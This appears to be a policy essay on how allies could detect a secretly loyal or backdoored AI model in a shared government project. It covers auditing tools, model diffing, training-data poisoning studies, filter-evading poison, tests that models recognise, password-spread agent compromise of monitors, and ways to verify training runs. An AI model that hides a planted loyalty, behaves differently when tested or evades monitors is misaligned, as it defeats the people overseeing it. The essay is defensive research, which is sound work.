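*AuditBench* does give success rates, and they are less favourable to white-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders did help the agent detect one model's scepticism of AI regulation, in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, but with two of the better questioning tools it succeeded in 15.

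The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, was part of the problem. It sometimes had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Human experts or stronger AI investigators might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they packaged a tool for the agent mattered as much as the tool itself, though they think packaging may matter less as agents improve.

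*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also found no single best approach. Methods based on prompting worked best in two of its three settings, and white-box methods worked best in the third. Inspectors can't know in advance which setting a tampered model will resemble, so they would want to use both kinds of method, which requires access to the model's weights.

There is little white-box evidence on secret loyalties specifically. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says inspectors should check whether the model treats one particular person or state as a special reason for acting, compared with similar persons or states. This could be hard to separate from ordinary knowledge about a famous politician, and a loyalty with a narrow trigger may leave only a faint trace. *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed hackathon project from 2026, claims to distinguish loyal models from clean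 ones perfectly, even on prompts that never mention the principal (the person or state the model is loyal to). But it used models with under two billion weights, needed a clean twin that differed from the loyal model in about 120 fragments of training text, and had to repeat the measurement for each principal. By the project's own account, it detected models that liked the principal but did not treat the principal as a reason to act.

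Inspectors can also mistake a technique's success on known cases for an ability to detect new ones. In the sandbagging game, several white-box techniques looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after learning which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked on models whose status was unknown.

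### Comparing the model with earlier versions

If inspectors have an earlier version they trust, they only need to understand how the new one differs from it. Researchers call this model diffing. It suits a joint project well because the members will receive a series of versions and will mainly want to know what the leading government did between one and the next.

The simplest approach compares the two versions' predictions. Kocher and colleagues give both versions the same ordinary web text and calculate, for every fragment v that could come next after a text x,

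Δ(v, x) = s_new(v | x) − s_old(v | x),

where s is the score that each version assigns to v before the program turns scores into probabilities. They then list the fragments whose scores rise most often. A model trained on documents about baking may score "cake" slightly higher even in texts that have nothing to do with food. When the researchers applied this to models with planted biases, a single pass produced words related to roughly a third of them, without anyone guessing what to look for.

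The method needs only the scores, so a partner that can't get the weights could ask the project to keep old versions running and to show the scores alongside the answers. Answers without scores may also be useful for comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model describing the differences between two versions did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

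Inspectors who have both sets of weights can compare them directly. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights and tested several ways of translating the changes into lists of words. Their best method placed a word that named the hidden behaviour among the first ten on its list in 11 of 12 settings, and no method worked in every case. However, the researchers knew which word they were looking for, which an inspector would not, and they caution that the score is not a detector.

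For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. With these controls, they found that two apparent detections reflected the extra training rather than the backdoor. Allied inspectors would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because almost all changes between two versions of a shared model will be legitimate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists this among the challenges of model diffing. One remedy it describes requires the data from the latest round of training as well as both versions of the model.

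In most experiments, by contrast, the planted behaviour accounts for much of the difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed how visible such narrow training can be, and Kocher and colleagues cite the same research to argue that these models are unrealistically easy to catch. But laboratory models may also in some ways be harder to catch than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 altered models and found that one common white-box tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. A careful government would presumably keep its tampered model fully capable. So it is unclear whether inspectors of a real shared model would do better or worse than the published figures.

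Comparing the finished model with an earlier version won't reveal tampering that happened before members saved their first copy, because both versions contain it. Members should therefore save copies early and often. Frequent copies would also make the differences between one copy and the next smaller and easier to explain.

### Knowing whom to suspect

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have a place to start because a secret loyalty always serves a particular principal. Allied inspectors can list the likely principals, an advantage that most auditors lack, since a model that goes wrong by accident could do so in countless ways.

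For leading American models, the list might have about 25 high-priority names: senior officials in hostile states, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal model, and the heads of AI companies. Including every technical insider who could reach the training machines would expand it to between 500 and 2,000 names. The *Research Agenda* recommends working through the list in order of priority, using scenarios in which each principal's interests are at stake and matched controls for comparison.

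A partner in a joint project could use an even shorter list. Dutch inspectors would start with the US government, the president and the contractor's senior executives, and add others later. They would begin at Lamerton and Roger's fourth level, the first at which questioning revealed anything.

But even with a short list of principals, the inspectors still don't know what situation activates the loyalty, so they have to test every possible principal in every possible situation. Lamerton and Roger think a brute-force search would be prohibitively expensive even for moderately long lists. Testing five suspects in 200 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations, or 100,000 with four controls for every suspect. A government could probably afford that, but it could not be sure that the 200 situations included the right one.

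Controls are also harder to find for a leading government than for a politician. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, another unreviewed hackathon report from 2026, gives a simple example of a test with controls. A model with 7 billion weights denied having any loyalty, but it was consistently more lenient towards one company when its auditor changed only the company's name in otherwise identical cases. The United States, however, has no close equivalent. A model may treat it differently from Australia because it is more powerful, or because American writing dominates the training data. Inspectors who found a pro-American slant would still have to decide whether it was an innocent bias. Comparing the model with an earlier version, or with an independent model, would help them more than comparing how it treats different countries.

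Scenarios about trade or intelligence disputes between Washington and The Hague would test only for loyalty to the American state. To test for loyalty to the president, inspectors would need separate scenarios, such as standoffs between him and the courts.

### Models that recognise a test

The *Research Agenda* warns that models can detect when someone is evaluating them. The more precisely inspectors target their tests, the easier the tests are to recognize. This matters most if the loyalty is broad, because hundreds of invented disputes between two allies, identical except for the names, would clearly signal to such a model that it should hide its loyalty.

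Partners' own ministries are a good source of more realistic test material. Partners could take real requests that officials had sent to the model, change the country or person concerned, and run them again. Most governments would want to do this only on their own machines, because the files would be confidential and the tests would reveal whom they suspected, which is another practical reason to hold the weights. These tests would do little to reveal a loyalty that affects the model's behavior only during a war or a coup, because ministries have no real files from a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

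White-box methods might avoid the problem if a loyalty leaves traces inside the model even when the model isn't acting on it. The *LoyalLens* result suggests that it does, but nobody should rely on that result until someone reproduces it on large models without a clean twin to compare against.

### Rehearsing the attack

Inspectors can also learn what tampering looks like by doing it themselves. If they have roughly the attacker's skill and computing power, they can make their own disloyal copies of a model, study the signs this leaves, and search for those signs in the real one. An attacker would also want to confirm that the loyalty had taken hold, so it must be detectable to somebody. This gives inspectors only limited reassurance, because the attacker knows the principal and the trigger and can test for them directly.

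Allies' ability to rehearse the attack also depends on access. A partner that had given up its own frontier work could not repeat the main training run, but post-training needs far fewer machines, so with the weights it could practise that part. It would have to guess which procedure the other government used. It also could not simply rely on existing backdoor research, which *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* considers insufficient for secret loyalties. Rehearsal would also teach every participating government how to make a disloyal model.

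Its greatest value may lie in measuring the inspectors. Suppose one team plants loyalties in copies of the shared model and another team, which doesn't know which copies are clean, tries to find them. The members then know what share the inspectors catch, and can say how much a failed search should reassure them. If p is the probability of tampering before the search, d is the share of tampered models that inspectors catch, and they raise no false alarms, the probability of tampering after they find nothing is

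p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose a partner initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has been tampered with. If its inspectors catch 58 per cent of tampered models, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, a search that finds nothing lowers that estimate to 4.5 per cent. If they catch 22 per cent, the tools' average on the hardest group of models in that paper, the estimate falls only to 8 per cent. They would have to catch 90 per cent to lower it to about 1 per cent.

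Even a measured rate would be too optimistic if the attacker knew how the inspectors worked. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that attackers can in principle make backdoors undetectable, and that those who anticipate a defence can evade it. In a mutual inspection scheme, the leading government would help write the test procedures and would see the rehearsal results. It could run every agreed test on a tampered model and release the model only once it passed. Partners would therefore do better to keep some of their tests secret, even from one another.

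## What can partners learn by inspecting the data, the code and the training run?

An attacker who knows the tests for a finished model can keep adjusting it until it passes. Records of how the model was made are harder to alter afterwards. Partners could therefore ask for the text the model learned from, the rules used to score its answers, the training code, the versions saved during training, and the instructions given to people and AI agents. They would also have to confirm that these records belong to the model their ministries are using.

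### The main training data

An attacker can tamper with the main training data using very little text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text. Each poisoned document began with a normal passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

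Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to hide them.

Suppose a shared model's training data contain N = 1 billion documents, of which k = 250 are poisoned. An inspector who reads n documents at random will come across at least one of the 250 with probability

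P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−kn/N).

If she reads a million documents, kn/N is 0.25 and P is about 22 per cent. To reach 95 per cent she would have to read about 12 million, which would take a hundred people a year at a minute per document. An AI screener could read the whole billion, so sample size need not be the obstacle. Recognising a poisoned document on reading it is harder.

The documents in this experiment would be easy to recognise because much of each one is random text. The backdoor was also very simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more dangerous backdoor and less conspicuous documents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion word fragments, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used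 clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. In their most effective design, the poisoned documents resembled forum answers, manual pages or notes on software changes, and linked a certain kind of file path to a certain command. The command downloads a program from the attacker's web address and runs it, so the attacker can change the program at any time.

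The backdoor survived, and any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic could trigger it. The researchers wrote about a thousand requests in which such a path came up naturally. The largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of these requests, and the two smaller agents did so on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tests of ability. A trigger made of rare punctuation marks worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests for the largest agent. In a shared government model, the trigger might be the name of a partner's defence ministry, which appears in that ministry's files anyway.

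A share of 0.1 per cent is far more text than 250 documents. But the largest model was still vulnerable some of the time at 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 fragments, which is close to the 420,000 fragments in the 250 documents of the earlier experiment. These models are all small, and none had anything as complicated as a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger give some idea of how much more data a loyalty might need. Their 7-billion-weight model fully learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase within 900 training examples, whereas a narrow loyalty to one politician took about 60,000 conversations, some of them counterexamples. If broader loyalties need even more data, inspectors would have more to find.

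Partners could not tell who wrote a poisoned document just by finding it. A leading government could post such documents on the open web as easily as a stranger could, and then collect them through the project's normal procedures.

### Recognising a bad document

Lamerton and Roger also tested screening. They mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture from one to five for concern. Then they checked how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

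| Share of poisoned conversations in the mixture | Given the top rating, out of 100 | Really poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The counts are tiny, so the percentages are rough. Still, every sample had two false alarms, while the number of bad conversations to find kept falling. On average, samples of this size would contain about twelve, six and three bad conversations, so the screener gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single real hit is enough to start an investigation, which is surely right when there are only three conversations to read.

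The same screener would be hopeless on the main data. If r is the share of bad documents, d the proportion of them that a screener flags and f the proportion of innocent documents that it flags by mistake, then precision is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

The samples suggest that the screener catches about 40 per cent of bad documents (d) and wrongly flags about 2 per cent of harmless ones (f). With 250 bad documents in a billion, it would flag 100 of them along with 20 million harmless ones. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless document in ten million. Better screeners and repeated passes would help. Inspectors can also search for strings that turn up suspiciously often, because all 250 documents have to teach the same association. Hu and colleagues' documents, for example, all taught the model the same web address.

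The conversations in this test were also very easy to recognise as poison, because in them an AI model encouraged political violence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made their pro-British models with poison that was very hard to recognise. They told one model, the teacher, to love the United Kingdom and to give very short answers to 52,000 everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that matched a list of about a hundred British references, or that an AI judge found at all favourable to Britain, and trained other models on the rest. In one surviving example, the teacher converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit and answers "59°".

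The researchers then tried and failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Word counts and AI judges flagged at most 6 per cent of them, about the same rate as for clean examples. One judge had a full description of the attack and its target, and picked up, for instance, the British term "bin liners" in a list of party supplies. But when the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the examples this judge had passed, the model still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56 per cent of answers, compared with 50 per cent when they had removed a random tenth of the data. Having another model reword every answer reduced this only to 44 per cent. The filters were reasonable, since they caught every example of an older backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word.

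So far, this attack has worked only when the attacker controlled a large part of the dataset. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues added clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples and not on their number, unlike in the experiments with 250 documents. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. An outsider could hardly write two fifths of the main training data, but a government that supplied an entire post-training dataset could poison all of it.

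### Post-training data and reward rules

Partners could read all of a small post-training dataset. Ten readers spending a minute on each answer would get through 52,000 short answers in a little over two weeks. They would notice crude tampering, such as examples in which the model takes the leading government's side in every trade dispute, but they would probably see nothing wrong with the pro-British data. Draganov and colleagues thought those examples looked harmless, although they did not formally test human reviewers.

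In that experiment, the evidence of tampering was the instruction for the teacher to love the United Kingdom. Partners should therefore ask who or what wrote each answer, and under which instructions. If they cannot find out, they could discard the answers and have a model they choose write new ones to the same requests. This ought to remove a bias the original writer introduced, provided nobody has also tampered with the replacement model.

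Partners would also need to examine how the project scores the model's answers later in post-training. Some scores come from short programs, such as one that checks whether a piece of software runs, and inspectors can read that code. Inspectors can also read the written guidelines that human raters follow. A guideline telling raters to prefer answers that flatter one government would be strong evidence of tampering. Often, the scores come from a second AI model trained on human judgments. Nobody can determine that model's preferences by reading its weights, so inspectors would need its training data too. Attackers can also poison this data, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that enter a model this way.

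At this stage the model also learns from text it writes itself, so there is no complete dataset to examine in advance. Inspectors would need the list of tasks, the scoring rules, and a log of every attempt and its score. Forethought is particularly wary of data added midway through training. An insider with access to the half-trained weights could train a disloyal copy, calculate how the copy's weights differ from the original's, and search for innocent-looking examples that would push the original in the same direction. Forethought raises this as a question for research, not as something anyone has done. As a precaution, it proposes accepting data added midway only after tracing and vetting their source.

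### Training code and saved versions

The training code determines which files the program reads, which documents it filters out and in what order the stages run. Inspectors who read it could find a line that adds an unlisted dataset, an exception in the filters for certain websites, or an additional round of training after the members had approved the model. They would miss tampering that is only in the data. In the file-path experiment, the attacker never changed the code, so an inspector could have read all of it and found nothing wrong.

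Versions of a model saved during training can help inspectors date a change. In the gibberish experiment, the backdoor began to work once a model had read a certain number of the poisoned documents. Inspectors who knew the trigger could test each saved version to see when the behaviour appeared. If a project saved 200 versions while training on a billion documents, they would have about five million documents left to search.

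The results of Hu and colleagues suggest how this method could go wrong. At the end of the main training run, their models rarely produced the malicious command because they had not yet learned the format of requests to an agent. The next stage taught them that format with clean data, after which the file-path trigger succeeded 92 per cent of the time in the largest model. An inspector who compared the versions before and after that stage would conclude that someone had poisoned the post-training data, and would investigate the wrong people. She could avoid this mistake by giving every saved version the same short course of clean post-training before testing it.

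A clean final stage of training under the partners' own control may not remove earlier tampering. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. But in the more recent experiment, two further stages of clean post-training left the success rate almost unchanged, at 92.7 per cent.

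### Instructions to researchers and AI agents

A project can store every order it gives to AI agents, because they receive their orders as text, whereas a director can ask a human colleague for something improper in a corridor and leave no record. The fictional Dr Reeves's order to embed a loyalty would have stayed on file as evidence of intent, provided he could not switch off the log. As AI takes over more of the research, a complete log of instructions could become one of the most valuable things for partners to inspect.

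However, agents that are already loyal do not need orders. Forethought also describes an attack in which an insider inserts a password into the project's code or into the standing instructions of its AI agents. Agents that read the password begin to serve the insider and pass the password on to the other agents they work with. Inspectors reading the log would see the password but might not recognise it. Hu and colleagues' trigger was an ordinary file path, which would not stand out in a large software project.

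People could read only a small sample of the instructions, so AI monitors would have to check most of them. If the monitors ran on the same tampered model, the password could compromise them too. Partners would be safer with monitors they had built on a different model, even a weaker one. For human staff, Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls and programmes to detect insider threats. The access controls would help here mainly by forcing anyone who wanted to change the model to go through systems that keep a record.

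### Matching the records to the model

The leading government could still show its partners one dataset and train on another, or let them examine one model and run a different one. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that AI companies did not reliably prevent such swaps. It thinks a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, because the attacker doesn't need to hide the disloyalty in a model that no auditor will examine.

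For a partner that holds the weights, preventing a swap is fairly simple. When training ends, staff from all the member governments together calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, and each government signs it with its own secret key. Inspectors recalculate the fingerprint before they examine the model, and every ministry's servers do so before they start it. The signed record should also cover the standing instructions and the surrounding software. Operators often compress a model's weights to make it run faster, which changes the fingerprint, so the members would have to approve and sign each compressed version too.

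A partner with only remote access has to trust the operator. The leading government could calculate the fingerprint from the approved file and answer requests with a different model. Some chips can measure the software they load and sign the measurement with a key that the operator cannot read, but then the partner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may well be in the leading country. If the partner was allowed a reference copy of the model, it could send the same requests to the copy and to the operator's server and compare the answers. That would expose a complete replacement, but probably not a server that sent only a few chosen officials' requests to a different model.

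The project would have to commit to its training data before training starts. It calculates a fingerprint for every document, combines these in pairs and calculates a fingerprint for each pair, then repeats this until a single fingerprint remains, which it gives to all the members. If there are a billion documents, inspectors can later pick any one and confirm that it was in the original set using about thirty of the intermediate fingerprints. The leading government cannot then remove or replace an embarrassing document without being detected. It could still refuse to show one, but the refusal would be obvious.

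Such a code proves what was in the declared dataset, but not that the training run used nothing else. Partners could compare the chip time used with the amount of text declared, but they would notice only large additions, and 250 documents would take up less than a millionth of a large run. To catch small additions, they would need their own staff or devices at the training site to record what went into the chips, or they would need to re-run part of the training, from one saved version to the next, and check that it led to the same weights.

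Banerjee and Aarne likewise call for tamper-proof logs and for auditable records of which data a developer used and where the data came from. Forethought expects that without a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits of the finished model will in the end be insufficient. It adds that if the record proves necessary, companies may have to start building the systems for it well before the danger arises. The same would apply to a joint project, because nobody can make a trustworthy record of a training run that has already finished.

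### Britain's Huawei inspectors

Britain spent years inspecting source code from Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment British telephone networks used, without being sure that it was the code in use. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and outside auditors checked every year that they could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. In 2018, its staff of fewer than 40 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the network operators.

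Before equipment can run source code, the manufacturer has to turn it into machine code with a set of programs, in a process called a build. To show that the source code matched the machine code, the inspectors had to build each product themselves and get a result equivalent to the one that Huawei shipped. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), by the government-led board that oversaw the centre, describes the results of a trial with four products. One product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The inspectors had not finished validating the other three products.

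Huawei's development practices caused the problem. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools could produce different results from the same source code, and components with identical version numbers had significantly different contents. The board wrote that until the company fixed this, nobody could be confident that the code the inspectors had examined was the code running in British networks.

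British officials first demanded proper version control from Huawei in 2010. The inspectors described many of the defects in 2016, but Huawei rejected their findings at the time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records the first real progress. During 2020, Huawei supplied eight product builds that the inspectors could link to their source code, and it promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain from December of that year. This took a decade, even though Huawei had an obvious commercial reason to satisfy the inspectors.

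The inspectors also depended on other people's decisions. In 2020 Huawei missed the agreed delivery date for six of the nine pieces of hardware they had requested. Uncertainty about a new telecommunications law led to a contractual issue that limited which products the government could choose to examine. American trade sanctions against Huawei also reduced the centre's output until its owners moved the centre into a separate company. Allied inspectors of a shared model could have similar problems, for instance if the leading government's export rules covered the tools they needed.

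Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believed the defects resulted from poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. That offers little reassurance to allies who want to detect tampering, because in records as disorderly as Huawei's, an inspector would struggle to tell a deliberate substitution from an accidental error. A government with something to hide might prefer to keep its records disorderly.

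Members of a joint AI project that hold the weights would know exactly which model they are running. Confirming that those weights came from the stated data and code would be harder than anything the Huawei inspectors attempted, because building a large model means training it. A second training run may not produce exactly the same weights unless the developers plan for it.

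## Does training its own copy protect a partner?

A partner with the declared data and code and enough chips could run the training again and see whether the same model came out. It could also train the finished weights further, or build a separate model from data it chose itself. Each would give it its own copy, but they protect against different kinds of tampering.

| Kind of copy | What the partner starts from | What it can reveal | What it inherits |
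|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | The declared data, code and starting weights | Departures from the declared recipe | Anything hidden in the declared data |
| Continued training | The finished shared weights | Very little by itself | Possibly everything hidden in the weights |
| Independent model | Data and code that the partner chose | Differences in behaviour between the two models | Only what both models took from common sources |

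### Repeating the run

Suppose the leading government declares a dataset but secretly adds documents during training that give the model a hidden loyalty. A partner that trains on the declared data will get a different model, which shows that the declaration was incomplete. If the government had included those documents in the declared dataset, the partner's model would match perfectly and have the same hidden loyalty. Retraining therefore tests only whether the records are true, so partners would still have to screen the data.

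Repeating a whole frontier run costs about as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper method, which they call proof of training data. The developer gives inspectors the data in the order of use, the code, and the versions of the weights saved along the way. The saved versions divide the run into segments, and inspectors can re-run any segment separately. They load the version from the start of the segment (W₀), train it on the declared data, and compare their result (Ŵ) with the version that the developer saved at the end (W₁). The error is

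e = 2‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. Inspectors accept the segment if e is below an agreed tolerance, because even an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights.

Choi and colleagues add a test that needs little enough computing to use on every segment. A model briefly memorises the documents it has just been trained on, so it predicts them better than similar documents it was not trained on. The effect is strongest in the next saved version and then fades. Inspectors can therefore check a small sample of documents to confirm that the model was trained on each one at the point given in the records. With a sample of 1 per cent, the new checks add about 1.3 per cent to the computing needed for the run.

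The method also stops a developer from inventing an innocent dataset afterwards. The developer has to calculate the order of the documents from the fingerprints of the whole dataset, so changing a single character reshuffles all the documents. An invented dataset would produce a different order, which would not match what the saved versions had memorised.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a small model with 124 million weights and 18 segments. They caught faked records that joined two different runs, as well as extra text in a single segment. The memorisation test could not detect the extra text, because inspectors can't test for documents they don't know about. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. The smaller of the two additions they tested was 5 per cent of a segment, or about 25 million word fragments, nearly sixty times as much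 text as the 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment. They acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, and that it cannot yet find inserted backdoors.

### How many segments to re-run

Even if every re-run were conclusive, inspectors would detect tampering only if they re-ran an altered segment. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the leading government has altered five, and inspectors re-run 100 at random, using about a tenth of the original compute. The probability that they miss all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so they have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would have to re-run about 450 segments.

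| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one after re-running 10% | After re-running 25% | After re-running 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A careful attacker would alter as few segments as possible. If the run used a billion documents, each segment would contain a million, so 250 poisoned documents would easily fit in a single segment. The chance of discovery would then be no higher than the share of the run that inspectors repeated.

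Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing some segments deliberately. They should always re-run any segment in which the weights moved unusually far, as well as the last segments, because less training follows that could weaken the effects of tampering there. They should also reveal which segments they will re-run only after the leading government has handed over fingerprints of every saved version. If it knew the list in advance, it could tamper only with other segments.

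Allies could also divide the work, since each segment starts from a saved version and different governments can re-run different segments at the same time. Eight allies could check the whole run for an eighth of its cost each, although each would rely on the other seven for most of the result. If two allies checked each segment, the cost would rise to a quarter each, and no single ally could hide tampering by the leading government.

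The leading government would have to give its most valuable data and code to whoever re-runs the training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would take a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". They had rivals such as the United States and China in mind. Close allies would probably find it easier, but they would still have to build the data centre.

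### Runs that do not repeat exactly

The tolerance in Choi and colleagues' test is a weakness, because an attacker can hide a small alteration inside it. Inspectors need the tolerance because computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the result. A common 16-bit format can store 65,504 but not 65,503. If a chip adds 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, it gets 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result back to −65,504, and the final answer is 0. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Hawkeye*, and also found that two models of Nvidia chip gave different answers to the same short multiplication. A training run involves an enormous number of such sums, and the small differences accumulate.

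Developers can prevent much of the variation between training runs if they plan ahead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people often overstate the problem, and that carefully controlling random numbers and the order of operations largely solves it. That generally works only if both runs use the same kind of chip and the same software version. A partner with older chips than the leading government's could not count on an exact match.

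In September 2026 the company Gensyn published a model that anyone can check on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe how they fixed the order of every sum, the source of every random number and the sequence of the data, so that an Nvidia chip, an Apple laptop and an ordinary processor all produce identical weights. Training the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, took 48 chips about a month. Gensyn released the training data, a saved version for every 100 steps, and a fingerprint for each step. An inspector can replay one step at home and compare fingerprints, and a single extra document in that step would change the result.

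That closes the gap in the older method, but inspectors still have to replay the right step. The run had roughly 85,000 steps of 4.7 million fragments each, and 250 poisoned documents would fit into a single step. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to split the whole run among themselves, an arrangement that would also suit a group of allies.

But exact repetition slows training. On six machines, the software ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary training software, and calculating a fingerprint at every step slowed it further. Gensyn expects to reduce the slowdown from fingerprinting considerably. The leading government would have to accept the slower software for the original run, because partners can't make that run exactly repeatable afterwards. Gensyn's library of operations is also proprietary, so members would have to inspect it too, or write their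 own.

*Hawkeye*, by contrast, leaves the original run at full speed. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and order their sums, then wrote a program that imitates the chips on an ordinary processor. In every test, it reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, down to the last bit. But it reproduces only that operation. Inspectors would also need to know in what order thousands of chips combined their results, and an ordinary processor is so much slower that they could check only small samples.

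Progress since 2023 has mostly been in checking the main training run, and post-training remains harder to check. Gensyn's audit covers only the main run. Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, because nobody can fix the data in advance. If the project had logged every answer and score, inspectors could in principle replay the updates from the log, but they would still have to confirm that the model wrote those answers and that the scoring rules produced those scores. Even a perfect audit of the main run alone would therefore leave allies exposed to tampering during post-training.

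### Training on from the shared weights

A partner that cannot afford to repeat any of the original training might train the shared model further on data it trusts, hoping to remove any tampering. This is the cheapest way for a partner to make its own copy, but also the least useful for security.

The results so far are mixed. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived clean post-training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary further training on good examples sharply reduced hidden behaviour in AI agents that write software. But some of it could remain, and reinforcement learning afterwards sometimes strengthened it again. The study also found that an attacker who expects further training can prepare for it. It leaves open whether longer training or different data would remove the behaviour completely.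 These experiments tested simple backdoors in narrow settings, and nobody has shown how a broad loyalty would respond to further training.

The partner also could not tell whether the cleaning had worked. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure how often the behaviour appeared before and after the extra training. A ministry that did not know the trigger would see a model that behaved well both times. The new weights would no longer match the fingerprint that all the members had signed, so the ministry could not rely on its allies' inspections either.

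### A model the leading government did not make

An independent model would free a partner from depending on the leading government's data and code. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, offer a close parallel, because developers usually build a new compiler with the old one. "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, shows how to exploit this with a compiler that has two tricks. It adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program, and it copies both tricks into any new compiler it builds. An attacker could then delete the tricks from the source code. People who read the source would find nothing wrong, but if they rebuilt the compiler with the altered one, the tricks would return.

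A repeated training run has the same weakness if an earlier model helped prepare it. That model may have filtered the web text, written the example answers and scored the new model's attempts. If a partner repeats the run with the same earlier model, its copy will also contain anything the earlier model passes on.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a defence for compilers called diverse double-compiling. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler obtained elsewhere, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If builds are repeatable, the final program should be identical to the suspect compiler, and any difference shows that the suspect does not correspond to its source code. The second compiler can be slow and can even contain other malicious code, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

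Partners could use half of this method by repeating post-training with an independent model as the helper and keeping everything else the same. The new version would never match the shared model exactly, because a different helper writes different answers, so partners would lose the certainty of Wheeler's test. They could still compare how the two versions behave. If the shared model favoured Washington in trade disputes and the new version did not, they would have good reason to suspect the old helper. Even a rival power's model could serve as the new helper, provided its makers had not also planted a loyalty to Washington. In that case, partners should use the new version only for comparison, since the helper might have passed on a loyalty of its own.

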